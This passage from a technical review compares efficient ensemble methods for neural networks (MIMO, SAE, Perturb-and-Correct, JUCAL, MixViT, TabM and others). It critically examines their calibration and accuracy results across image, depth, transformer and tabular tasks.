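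The baseline is unusually weak, though. Ferianc and Rodrigues used a small network without data augmentation or a weight penalty, and it overfitted quickly. Other papers report about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for the larger Wide ResNet. The comparison may therefore mostly measure how well each method resists overfitting. The ECE figures also don't include temperature scaling, which would probably have removed much of the single network's overconfidence.

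The learned weights contributed little. With fixed weights, MIMMO reached 62% accuracy and an ECE of 0.16. Going from one input to two had a larger effect. A related network with one input and similar exits needed as many operations as MIMMO but reached only 55% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.35. Training on pairs of images may have substituted for the missing augmentation. Using more than two inputs didn't help, since MIMMO's accuracy was 60% with both four and eight. But its accuracy held up far better than MixMo's, which fell to 29% with eight.

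### Searching over inputs and exits

The Single Architecture Ensemble (SAE) of Ferianc and colleagues treats these designs as special cases of one network with N inputs and K exits per input. One input and one exit give an ordinary network, one input with several exits gives an early-exit ensemble, several inputs with one exit give MIMO, and several inputs with all exits give MIMMO. During training, all the exits are active and the network learns how much weight to give each. At test time it keeps only the K best for each input. Each exit has its own output layer because sharing one, as MIMMO does, made the results worse.

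The search used validation data to choose N and K, along with the width and several training settings. On Tiny ImageNet, it found a network with several inputs and some of the possible exits. This network's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the best deep ensemble's, its ECE was 4 points better, and it needed 3.2 times fewer operations and 1.5 times fewer parameters. In the first version of their paper, Ferianc and colleagues report that the network matched the ensemble's accuracy on corrupted images to within the variation between runs, again with better average ECE.

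No design was best on every task. The deep ensemble was slightly better on blood cell images, an early-exit network was best on chest X-rays, and a MIMO network had about the same NLL as the deep ensemble on a regression task with retina images.

The search's calibration results are less certain for two reasons. The researchers tuned training settings for SAE, but varied only the architecture and the number of members for the deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble. Some averages also include very few networks. The lowest average ECE on Tiny ImageNet, 0.05 for four inputs and one exit, comes from a single configuration. The next lowest, 0.07 for two inputs and four exits, averages 71 configurations and is much firmer evidence. Ordinary networks in the same search averaged 0.35.

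### Ensembles made after training

All the designs above have to be in place before training starts. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) instead makes an ensemble from one trained network. For each member, it adds random noise to the weights of a hidden layer. It then refits the next layer by least squares to keep that layer's outputs on a sample of training images as close as possible to the original ones. The members should then agree on images similar to the training images but can still differ on others.

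Suppose one hidden unit responds to fur and another to whiskers, and the two always appear together in the training images. The next layer adds the two units, so its output is 2 when both are present. For one member, the noise raises the fur unit to 1.5. Refitting the next layer with the smallest change to its weights gives 0.77 for fur and 0.85 for whiskers, which brings the output back to 2. For another member, the noise lowers the fur unit to 0.5, and the refitted weights are 1.2 and 1.4. Both members still match the original network's output on every training image. On an image with fur but no whiskers, the original outputs 1, the first member 1.15 and the second 0.6.

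On CIFAR-10, Quint tested how well the ensemble separated familiar from unfamiliar images. The measure is again the chance that a familiar image looks more certain than an unfamiliar one:

| | Accuracy | Similar photographs | Very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-Correct | 95.59% | 91.55% | 95.09% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 96.56% | 91.10% | 94.63% |

Perturb-and-Correct was slightly better at detection and a point less accurate. The gap in detection on very different images is within the variation between runs. The lower accuracy is expected, because the correction makes the members reproduce the original network, including its mistakes on familiar data.

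On ImageNet, Quint applied the method to a large pretrained vision transformer. Accuracy fell from 81.07% to 80.83%, while NLL improved from 0.848 to 0.805 and ECE from 0.091 to 0.054. The ensemble's probabilities include a fitted temperature, which may account for part of the drop in ECE. A simple distance measure on the original network's features detected unfamiliar images better than the ensemble did.

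The method can also fail badly. In one series of experiments on predicting the movements of simulated robots, it separated familiar from unfamiliar situations almost perfectly for three robots but scored 34% on a humanoid, where random guessing would score 50%. So the humanoid ensemble was usually more certain in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones.

This design saves time in building the ensemble. Training the CIFAR-10 network took 8,010 seconds and turning it into an ensemble took at most about 100 more, whereas training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds. Prediction takes about as long as with a deep ensemble of the same size (7.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.3). But the members can share the computation up to the first altered layer. In the ImageNet experiment, that layer was in the last block of the transformer, so most of the network would need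 to run only once per image.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What the members share | Passes per prediction | Source of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Nothing | M | Random starting weights and data order |
| MIMO | The hidden layers, though training largely separates the channels | 1 | Unrelated training images and random starting weights |
| BatchEnsemble | One weight matrix per layer | M, often together in one enlarged batch | Each member's scaling vectors |
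| Masksembles | The weights where masks overlap | M | Fixed binary masks |
| Packed-Ensembles | Only the pass itself | 1 | Random starting weights |
| Early exits | All layers up to the earlier exit | 1 | Different depths |
| MIMMO and SAE | The hidden layers | 1 | Unrelated training images, different depths, or both |
| Perturb-and-Correct | All layers except the perturbed and refitted ones | M from the first perturbed layer onwards | Random changes to a trained network |

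## Does the calibration gain survive re-testing and temperature scaling?

The case that MIMO improves calibration rests largely on one comparison on CIFAR-100, in which Havasi and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.2% for MIMO and 8.6% for an ordinary network. Later papers that report the 2.2% copied it from that study. Other groups have since trained their own MIMO networks and got quite different figures.

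### MIMO trained again on CIFAR-100

Ramé and colleagues adapted the original code, trained their own MIMO networks and listed the ECE values in an appendix. The results below are for a Wide ResNet-28-10 at the end of training, with M = 2 for every multi-input network. The last column shows how much temperature scaling lowered the NLL.

| Network | ECE | NLL | Calibrated NLL | Removed by scaling |
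|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.47% | 0.762 | 0.736 | 0.026 |
| Ordinary, with Mixup | 1.62% | 0.673 | 0.663 | 0.010 |
| Ordinary, with CutMix | 4.95% | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.007 |
| Two networks | 5.15% | 0.672 | 0.660 | 0.012 |
| Two networks, with CutMix | 3.62% | 0.575 | 0.574 | 0.001 |
| MIMO, b = 2 | 6.32% | 0.724 | 0.691 | 0.033 |
| MIMO, b = 4 | 7.56% | 0.740 | 0.670 | 0.070 |
| Cut-MixMo, b = 4 | 4.53% | 0.548 | 0.536 | 0.012 |
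| Cut-MixMo, with CutMix, b = 4 | 1.95% | 0.533 | 0.532 | 0.001 |

MIMO did not improve ECE here. It matched the ordinary network with b = 2 and was about a percentage point worse with b = 4. It also brought no clear improvement on CIFAR-10, where ECE was 1.95% for the ordinary network and 1.89% and 1.98% for MIMO. Havasi and colleagues had reported a drop from 2.3% to 1.0% on CIFAR-10.

The original network had three subnetworks and these have two, so this isn't an exact replication. A third member should help somewhat. If M members are equally good and equally correlated, the variance among their predictions is proportional to (M − 1)/M, which is 1/2 for two members and 2/3 for three. By Rahaman and Thiery's argument, averaging three predictions therefore removes about a third more overconfidence than averaging two. Two separate networks lowered ECE by 1.3 points in the table, so by this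 rough estimate three would lower it by about 1.8, compared with the original drop of 6.4 points.

Something else must differ between the two sets of experiments, and it seems to affect ordinary ensembles too. The four-network deep ensemble of Havasi and colleagues cut ECE by 6.5 points, far more than the two-network ensemble here would suggest. The baseline accounts for some of this. Ramé and colleagues trained all their networks for 300 epochs with the same weight penalty, whereas the original experiments gave the ordinary network fewer epochs and a weaker penalty than MIMO. The ordinary network of Ramé and colleagues started with a lower ECE (6.47% instead of 8.6%), which left less to gain. Three subnetworks are also narrower than two, and narrow networks tend to be less overconfident. But Ramé and colleagues warn that ECE depended on hyperparameters and implementation details in their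 experiments, and I doubt anyone could trace the rest of the gap without running both versions with M = 3.

In these experiments, increasing batch repetition from b = 2 to b = 4 made MIMO, Linear-MixMo and Cut-MixMo more accurate but worsened their calibration, raising the ECE of each (for Cut-MixMo, from 4.19% to 4.53%). This would be expected if longer training makes a network more confident. A difference in batch repetition doesn't explain the better original figure, since Havasi and colleagues also used b = 4 on CIFAR.

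A single network trained with Mixup has the lowest ECE in the table and takes no more compute to train than the ordinary network. However, its probabilities are much less informative than Cut-MixMo's, with a calibrated NLL of 0.663 against 0.536.

The table also helps explain a disagreement about combining ensembles with augmentation. Averaging two CutMix networks lowered ECE from 4.95% to 3.62%. Averaging can only lower confidence, and here it also raised accuracy, so the CutMix networks must have been mostly overconfident. The Mixup network has little overconfidence to remove, so averaging several such networks could easily produce the underconfidence that Wen, Jerfel and colleagues found.

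### What one temperature removes

Before temperature scaling, MIMO with b = 4 had an NLL 0.022 lower than the ordinary network's. Scaling widened the gap to 0.066, because MIMO was more overconfident and so improved more from the correction. MIMO with b = 2 was better than MIMO with b = 4 before scaling, but worse afterward.

A calibration gain can disappear while an NLL gain remains. Suppose, for example, that two models each classify 80% of images correctly in a two-class task. Model A has confidence 0.95 on every image. Model B has confidence 0.997 on the easy half of the images, where it is right 95% of the time, and 0.775 on the hard half, where it is right 65% of the time.

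| | ECE | NLL | ECE, scaled | NLL, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15.0% | 0.640 | 0% | 0.500 |
| Model B | 8.6% | 0.493 | 0% | 0.423 |

A temperature of about 2.1 lowers model A's confidence to 0.80, and a temperature of 2 lowers model B's to 0.95 and 0.65. Both models are then perfectly calibrated, so B no longer has an advantage in ECE. B still has the better NLL because it assigns higher confidence to easy images than to hard ones, and changing A's temperature cannot make A do the same.

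MIMO's accuracy advantage also remains after temperature scaling, and it probably explains most of MIMO's remaining lead in calibrated NLL. When Ramé and colleagues widened their ordinary network from width 5 to width 14, accuracy rose by 2.3 points and calibrated NLL fell by 0.083, or about 0.037 per point. MIMO with b = 4 was 1.3 points more accurate than the ordinary network. At that rate, the accuracy difference alone would account for about 0.047 of MIMO's 0.066 lead. The rest, roughly 0.02, may come from a better separation of easy and hard images.

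### Why the comparison should follow the correction

Ashukha and colleagues argue that log-likelihoods are comparable only when each model is evaluated at its best temperature. A network's temperature after training is partly an accident of the training procedure, and anyone can correct it afterwards with almost no computation. Comparing uncorrected models can therefore rank them arbitrarily.

Their clearest case is test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over randomly altered copies of the test image. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, adding it to a deep ensemble appeared to worsen the log-likelihood, but with temperature scaling it improved the log-likelihood. Scaling also shrank the apparent benefits of several Bayesian methods, which average predictions over random variations of the weights. On three architectures, ordinary networks mostly matched dropout and two other Bayesian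 methods once each was scaled with its best temperature.

ECE after temperature scaling would not be a good replacement. Ashukha and colleagues point out that ECE estimates are biased and that the bias can vary between models, so small differences aren't meaningful even when the temperature is fitted fairly. They prefer calibrated log-likelihood. To compute it, they randomly split the test set in half and score each half with the temperature fitted on the other, then average the results over five such splits.

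Ramé and colleagues fitted their temperatures in a similar way, after averaging the members' predictions. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* calls this joint scaling, as opposed to fitting a separate temperature for each member.

Ashukha and colleagues also proposed measuring an ensemble method by the number of separately trained networks that would perform equally well. They found that many popular methods average dozens of predictions but perform only as well as a few networks. Their study predates MIMO, but the MixMo figures allow a rough estimate. One ordinary network had a calibrated NLL of 0.736 and two had 0.660. By interpolation, MIMO is equivalent to about 1.6 networks with b = 2 and 1.9 with b = 4. That is a real gain for a single pass, even though the gain in ECE did not reappear.

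The recommendation covers only test images from the same source as the training data. Ramé and colleagues give this limit as their reason for reporting unscaled NLL on corrupted images, where MIMO did worse than the ordinary network. Overconfidence may well be the cause, because MIMO was already more overconfident than the ordinary network on clean images with b = 4. A temperature fitted on clean images might have reversed that result, but they don't report one.

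### The MIMO rows in the Packed-Ensembles paper

Laurent and colleagues compared MIMO with their own design and several others on three architectures. Every ensemble had four members, and the CIFAR figures are averages over five runs. "Detection" is the chance that a CIFAR image gets higher confidence than a photograph of a house number. Ashukha and colleagues consider this kind of measure comparable across models, because every model must separate the same two sets of images.

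| | Accuracy: single | MIMO | Deep ensemble | ECE: single | MIMO | Deep ensemble | Detection: single | MIMO | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 95.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 0.8% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 95.1% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.4% | 94.7% | 95.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 93.2% | 90.6% | 96.0% |
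| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.1% | 75.3% | 78.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% | 1.8% | 79.5% | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 77.9% | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% | 15.6% | 2.8% | 22.9% | 64.2% | 72.0% | 67.9% |

Except in the last row, MIMO looks much like a single network. Its accuracy is always within 0.7 points of the single network's, and it detects the house numbers better in three of the six cases and worse in the other three. Packed-Ensembles detected them better than the single network in all six.

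This apparent failure to replicate may not be a real test of MIMO, because the tables label the method "MIMO (ρ = 1)". At ρ = 1, MIMO becomes the naive multi-head network, the control it is supposed to beat. The paper's appendix gives settings for Masksembles and BatchEnsemble but not for MIMO, and its list of symbols omits ρ, so the label's meaning remains unclear.

The accuracies suggest that the label is literally true. Three independent subnetworks could be too many for a ResNet-18, and two could be too many for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Yet with four subnetworks, Laurent and colleagues lost no accuracy on the ResNet-18 and only 0.2 points on ImageNet. These results are hard to explain unless the outputs share all their features.

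These rows therefore probably don't test MIMO, so they are weak evidence against it. They are more useful as a repeat of the control experiment. As in the original paper, output layers trained on identical inputs gave little or no gain in accuracy but lowered ECE on CIFAR-100.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) describes the software library in which Laurent and colleagues released their code. Its benchmarks use MIMO with ρ = 0.5, so the inputs match only half the time. In one benchmark, ECE was 20.8% for a single network, 17.4% for MIMO and 14.6% for a deep ensemble, so MIMO achieved a little over half of the deep ensemble's improvement. Packed-Ensembles did well on CIFAR but had an ECE of 23.6% here, worse than the single network, which suggests that rankings by ECE don't transfer easily between tasks.

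### Why some deep ensembles had a worse ECE than one network

In the last row of the CIFAR table, the deep ensemble has a higher ECE (22.9%) than the single network (15.6%). The deep ensemble also had the higher ECE on ImageNet. The next table lists the ResNet-50 results in order of ECE, along with results on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

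| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | ECE on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 75.9% | 3.5% | 21.0% | 16.5% |
| Single network | 77.8% | 12.1% | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| MIMO (ρ = 1) | 77.6% | 14.7% | 23.4% | 5.9% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 77.9% | 18.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| Masksembles | 73.6% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 23.3% | 24.9% | 1.8% |

Laurent and colleagues don't report whether the networks were over- or underconfident, but the deep ensemble can't have been only overconfident. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence in any bin is at most that bin's error rate. Over the whole test set, overconfidence can therefore contribute no more to ECE than the overall error rate, which is 20.8%. The ECE is 23.3%, so at least 2.5 points must come from underconfidence. For the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, the error rate is 17.5% and the ECE is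 22.9%, so at least 5.4 points must come from underconfidence.

The true share is probably much larger. The order of the networks by ECE on ordinary test images is almost exactly reversed on ImageNet-R, as it would be if they differed mainly in confidence. Low confidence worsens calibration on ordinary images but improves it on ImageNet-R, where networks are usually too confident. If all the calibration error on ordinary images is underconfidence, average confidence was about 66% for the single network and 56% for the deep ensemble, a plausible drop when four networks disagree. If the single network had been overconfident instead, its average confidence would have been about 90%, and averaging would have had to lower it by about 34 points.

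The training recipes are consistent with this. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, Laurent and colleagues combined Mixup, CutMix, other strong augmentation and label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the true class to the others. All of these discourage confident predictions. On ImageNet they used the A3 recipe, which also mixes training images. In every CIFAR row with only light augmentation, the deep ensemble had a much lower ECE than the single network. Averaging lowered confidence with both kinds of recipe, but only the lightly augmented networks were overconfident to begin with.

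Underconfidence also changes how to read MIMO's best result. On CIFAR-100 with the Wide ResNet, MIMO's ECE was 2.8% and the single network's was 15.6%. If the single network was underconfident, MIMO did better there by being more confident, whereas averaging is supposed to reduce confidence. The unscaled NLLs in that row are also misleading. MIMO's was 0.822 and the deep ensemble's was 0.903, although the deep ensemble was 2.3 points more accurate. A temperature below 1 would sharpen the deep ensemble's probabilities and might well give it the lower NLL, the kind of reversal that Ashukha and colleagues warn about.

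Such a temperature would hurt calibration under distribution shift, because it would also raise confidence on ImageNet-R, where the deep ensemble's ECE was already down to 1.8%. That ECE seems to be low largely because underconfidence from training offsets the overconfidence that unfamiliar images cause. The single ResNet-50 at four times the width was well calibrated on ordinary images, with an ECE of 2.2%, but badly overconfident on ImageNet-R, with an ECE of 17.2%.

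The methods rank differently at detecting unfamiliar images on ImageNet. For photographs of textures, the single network scored 80.9%, MIMO 81.6%, the deep ensemble 83.4% and Packed-Ensembles 88.2%. But Laurent and colleagues scored the single network and MIMO by confidence, and the other ensembles by how much their members disagreed. MIMO's score is therefore comparable only with the single network's, and those two differ by only 0.7 points.

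### Correcting confidence and disagreement separately

JUCAL, the two-number correction by Heiss and colleagues, relies on the members' disagreement to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Let $f_m$ be the logits of member m and $\bar f$ their mean over the members. The corrected prediction is

$$p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right)$$

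The constant $c_1$ is a temperature applied to every member. A value of $c_2$ above 1 moves the members' logits away from their mean, and a value below 1 moves them towards it. JUCAL tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data.

In an example with two members and two classes, each member can be described by the difference between its two logits. The differences are 2.0 and 2.2 on a familiar image, and 1.1 and 3.1 on an unfamiliar one. Both pairs have a mean of 2.1, and plain averaging gives confidences of 0.89 and 0.85. With $c_1 = 0.75$ and $c_2 = 3$, the confidences become 0.94 and 0.62. Confidence rises on the familiar image, where the members agree, and falls on the unfamiliar one, where they don't. A single temperature would have moved both confidences in the same direction.

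Heiss and colleagues tested this on text classification, using predictions from language models that another group had fine-tuned. A greedy search picked ensembles of 5 or 50 from these models. The NLLs for models trained on the full datasets were:

| | DBpedia | News | SST-2 | SetFit | Tweet | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models | 0.038 | 0.168 | 0.136 | 0.547 | 0.510 | 0.117 |
| 5 models, one temperature | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.121 | 0.543 | 0.501 | 0.102 |
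| 5 models, JUCAL | 0.029 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.497 | 0.477 | 0.101 |
| 50 models, one temperature | 0.033 | 0.151 | 0.113 | 0.531 | 0.476 | 0.104 |
| 50 models, JUCAL | 0.029 | 0.142 | 0.109 | 0.497 | 0.468 | 0.098 |

JUCAL improved on a single temperature in every column, by 1% to 17% for the ensembles of five. Heiss and colleagues write that five models with JUCAL beat 50 temperature-scaled models on most datasets and metrics. For NLL, this was true on four of these six datasets, but on only one when the models were trained on a tenth of the data.

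JUCAL can also change which examples look most uncertain. One measure sets aside the model's least certain answers and averages the accuracy on the rest over all possible fractions set aside. For five models on SetFit, this average was 89.2% both before and after temperature scaling, and 92.4% with JUCAL. Temperature scaling adjusts overall confidence but barely changes how the examples rank, so it does little to help a user decide which answers to check first.

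The methods again ranked differently on ECE. Scaling each member before averaging was second only to JUCAL overall on the other measures, but it was among the worst methods on ECE.

The correction took at most about 13 minutes on ordinary processors, but it needs held-out data, and Heiss and colleagues note that their calibration sets were rather large. They mention MIMO only as a way to reduce the computation ensembles need. In principle JUCAL suits MIMO well, because a MIMO network already produces all its members' logits in one pass. The benefit would depend on how much the members disagree. If they are identical, as in a naive multi-head network, every $f_m$ equals $\bar f$, the constant $c_2$ cancels out of the formula, and JUCAL reduces to ordinary temperature scaling.

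## Do the methods work beyond small image classifiers?

Most of the results come from networks that classify small photographs. Researchers have since applied the methods to depth maps, transformers, tabular data and molecules. In these settings, the base network may have less spare capacity, and "calibration" can mean something different.

### A prediction for every pixel

*Probabilistic MIMO U-Net* (Baumann, Roßberg and Schmitt, 2023) adapts MIMO to pixel-wise regression, in which a network predicts a number for every pixel, such as the distance to that point in the scene. The base network is a U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages to capture the whole scene and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry fine detail directly from early layers to late ones.

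If the subnetworks shared skip connections, detail from one subnetwork's image could overpower another's prediction. The MIMO U-Net therefore gives each subnetwork its own small encoder and decoder, joined by skip connections, and shares only the core of the network. Together, the private parts have as many parameters as the layers they replace.

For every pixel, each subnetwork outputs a value μ and a scale b, which define a Laplace distribution (a peaked curve with wider tails than the normal distribution). The loss for a pixel with true value y is

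$$\ln b + \frac{|y-\mu|}{b}$$

A large b softens the penalty for an error but costs more through the logarithm, so the network does best when b matches the size of its typical error. The variance of the combined prediction has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} 2b_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The left part is the noise the members predict, and the right part is their disagreement. If two members predict 2.0 and 2.4 metres, both with b = 0.1, the noise contributes 0.02 and the disagreement 0.08.

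Baumann and colleagues found that the subnetworks learned at uneven speeds, so they weighted the losses to help whichever one was behind. With $\bar l_m$ for a subnetwork's mean loss over the last ten steps, its weight is

$$w_m = \frac{M\,e^{\bar l_m/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar l_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.3$$

Two subnetworks with mean losses of −3.0 and −3.3 get weights of 1.46 and 0.54. On indoor depth estimation, weighting the subnetworks this way reduced the mean absolute error from 0.026 to 0.020 and ECE from 0.029 to 0.008.

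ECE has a different meaning in regression. A model is calibrated if the ranges that it gives with 80% probability contain the true value 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels, so these figures aren't comparable with those for classifiers. NLL can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1. The depth results were:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Time | Mean absolute error | NLL | ECE |
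|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO U-Net, M = 2 | 7.4 | 4 ms | 0.020 | −3.386 | 0.008 |
| Dropout, 5 passes | 7.4 | 14 ms | 0.020 | −3.133 | 0.047 |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 7.4 | 27 ms | 0.019 | −3.134 | 0.078 |
| Evidential regression | 7.4 | 4 ms | 0.019 | −3.165 | 0.047 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 37.2 | 14 ms | 0.012 | −4.040 | 0.030 |

(Evidential regression uses one network, which also predicts how much evidence supports its answer.) The MIMO U-Net has by far the lowest ECE, but the deep ensemble's error is 40% smaller and its NLL is much better. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary U-Net trained with the same Laplace loss, so we can't tell how much of the good calibration comes from having two subnetworks.

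Input repetition makes the result look less secure:

| ρ | Mean absolute error | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | −3.386 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | −3.542 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.017 | −3.593 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | −3.696 | 0.044 |
| 0.7 | 0.014 | −3.805 | 0.047 |

As repetition (ρ) rises, the MIMO U-Net's accuracy approaches the deep ensemble's, but its near-perfect calibration disappears. At ρ = 0.7, it is no better calibrated than evidential regression and worse calibrated than the deep ensemble. A little repetition (ρ = 0.1) seems the best compromise here. Baumann and colleagues also found that repetition makes the members disagree less, which they expect to harm calibration on unfamiliar data.

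Their other task was to estimate how green vegetation is from satellite radar, which works through clouds. ECE was 0.030 with two subnetworks, 0.110 with three and 0.023 with four, against 0.153 for two separate U-Nets and 0.175 for five. Prediction errors were about the same for all of these. I see no reason why three subnetworks should be so much worse than two or four, which suggests that ECE varies a lot between training runs. The paper also describes the calibration curves of all methods on this task as almost perfect, which is hard to reconcile with ECEs as high as 0.352.

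In the radar results, disagreement among the MIMO U-Net's members made up about 3% of the total variance over water and 6% elsewhere. Calibration on familiar data therefore depended almost entirely on the noise that each member predicted. A single network can learn to predict this noise too, so the lack of a single-network baseline is a serious gap.

Disagreement matters more on unfamiliar data. When networks trained on indoor scenes were tested on street scenes, the MIMO U-Net's uncertainty rose about as much as the deep ensemble's, while evidential regression separated the two kinds of scene only modestly. Disagreement also rose where radio interference had corrupted a radar image of Dubai, and on types of land left out of training. In these tests uncertainty rose when it should, but Baumann and colleagues give no ECE for the unfamiliar scenes, so we can't tell whether it rose by the right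 amount.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. Its layers, or blocks, repeatedly update each token with information from the others. An additional class token collects the information used for the final prediction.

In *Adapting Multi-Input Multi-Output schemes to Vision Transformers*, Sun and colleagues first tried the obvious conversion, with a separate patch encoder and a separate output layer for each image. They compared it on CIFAR-100 with an ordinary transformer (a ConViT) and with their own design, MixViT:

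| Network | Accuracy without Mixup and CutMix | Accuracy with both | Average member, with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ConViT | 69.4% | 78.1% | – |
| MIMO | 73.0% | 77.2% | 74.8% |
| MixMo | 72.4% | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| MixViT | 80.7% | 82.1% | 81.6% |

Direct conversion helped only when the ordinary network had no mixing augmentation. With augmentation, both converted methods were worse than one ordinary transformer. Training on mixed inputs may have mainly substituted for Mixup and CutMix, which transformers need more than convolutional networks do.

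MixViT separates the subnetworks much later. During training, it fills each position with a patch from one of two images and passes the mixture through five shared blocks. It then adds a learned vector, the source embedding, to each token, marking which image it came from. Two more blocks and two output layers produce the predictions. At test time, the shared blocks process the whole image once, and the last two blocks run once per subnetwork, each time with a different source embedding. This takes about 1.25 times the computation of a single network.

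The source embedding was essential. In a single run without it, the error ratio, which measures the subnetworks' diversity, fell from 0.30 to 0.05, so the subnetworks were making nearly the same predictions. Giving each subnetwork its own class token didn't work either, because only one of the two learned to classify well.

With augmentation, MixViT was 4.0 points more accurate than the ordinary transformer. Its two members were 3.5 points better on average, and averaging their predictions added the other 0.5. Most of the benefit comes from learning better features, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They measured accuracy and diversity but not calibration. Averaging members that agree this often can't lower confidence by much. In a longer version of the work, Sun reports significant gains with another transformer, CaiT, and on datasets up to the size of ImageNet.

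According to Sun and colleagues, *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (2021) also found that applying MIMO directly to transformers fails. That paper combines ensembles with sparse mixtures of experts, networks in which some layers contain many alternative sublayers (the experts) and each token passes through only a few of them. Each token leaves many of the weights unused, so the ensemble members have room to differ.

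A network that engineers have already shrunk to fit a phone has few weights to spare, but convolutional MIMO subnetworks with separate channels leave half of a layer's weights unused even at M = 2. A large pretrained network may have plenty of weights, but pretraining has adapted them to one input at a time, and the network has never processed anything like the sum of two encoded images. Adding a second subnetwork would mean retraining much of the network, which could destroy the features that made it worth reusing.

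### Many inputs for speed

A network that accepts several inputs at once can also save time by processing different inputs together. In data multiplexing, a mixer combines N inputs into one representation, the network processes it once, and a demixer separates the result into N answers. With N = 4, a batch of 32 sentences needs eight passes instead of 32. Training resembles MIMO's, but at test time the inputs are different examples instead of copies of one example.

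*RevMUX* (2024) credits MIMO with preparing the way for multiplexing by showing that one pass can handle several inputs. Earlier multiplexing systems usually trained the language model together with the mixer and demixer. RevMUX instead keeps a pretrained language model fixed and trains small adapters around it.

Both transformers and convolutional networks can process more than two or three inputs at once. DataMUX, a 2022 system by Murahari and colleagues, led Sun and colleagues to suggest that transformers can hold many more subnetworks than convolutional networks. *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025), which applies the idea to communication hardware, reports that a convolutional network, Wide ResNet-28-10, handled eight tasks at once with 93.09% accuracy, compared with 97.01% for two. Each input first passes through its own filters, and doubling the number of filters helped most when there were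 many inputs.

Losing four points of accuracy may be worthwhile for someone who wants a quarter of the latency, but it is a large loss for an ensemble because the error rate more than doubles, from 3.0% to 6.9%. Averaging eight predictions would have to make up for that loss before it brought any gain.

An ensemble also needs subnetworks that compute different functions, because averaging identical ones gains nothing. A multiplexer works even if all its subnetworks compute the same function, as long as they keep their inputs separate. Good multiplexing results therefore show that the members can be accurate, but not that they differ enough to improve calibration. The language-model ensembles of Lin and colleagues don't provide that evidence either, because each member has its own adapter and doesn't share a pass with another input.

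### Tables of data

Shared ensembles suit tabular data (one example per row, one feature per column) because the usual networks are small and often leave much of a processor idle. These networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers. *TabM* makes 32 predictions with such a network and tests the result on 46 datasets.

Its designers considered MIMO but chose BatchEnsemble, in which members share a weight matrix and each scales the rows and columns differently. A MIMO network has to join the inputs for all its members end to end, so with 32 members, 1,000 features and 32 numbers per feature, the first layer would receive 1,024,000 numbers.

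The final design came from a series of changes. Training 32 separate MLPs side by side, as in Packed-Ensembles, worked better than training them independently, because training can stop when the average prediction is best rather than when each member's is. Sharing most of the weights through BatchEnsemble improved results further. On images, sharing weights usually lowers accuracy somewhat compared with a deep ensemble, but here it seems to have prevented overfitting.

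Most of the scaling factors were unnecessary, since keeping only those applied to the features before the first layer worked slightly better than keeping them all. The final version restores the other factors but starts them at 1, so the members initially differ only in how they scale the features.

Even the best of the 32 members was no better on its own than an ordinary MLP, but their average was clearly better. A search after training for the most useful members kept about nine on average, and these did slightly worse than all 32. The fraction of units that never activated fell from 29% with one member to 14% with 32, so sharing used more of the network, as Ramé and colleagues also found for MixMo. Adding too many members made the results worse, though larger networks could hold more before this happened.

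On a weather dataset with 13 million rows, one version of TabM had a typical error of 1.409, compared with 1.484 for an MLP and 1.423 for XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. This version of TabM took 1.3 hours to train, while the MLP took 15 minutes and XGBoost took 10 minutes.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoMETab*, have since measured TabM's ECE. The values for 64 and 128 members below follow from the percentage changes that they report:

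| Dataset | Accuracy, 32 members | ECE, 32 members | ECE, 64 | ECE, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto (product categories) | 82.2% | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Adult (income) | 86.1% | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 93.3% | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Churn (departing bank customers) | 84.6% | 0.022 | 0.084 | 0.047 |

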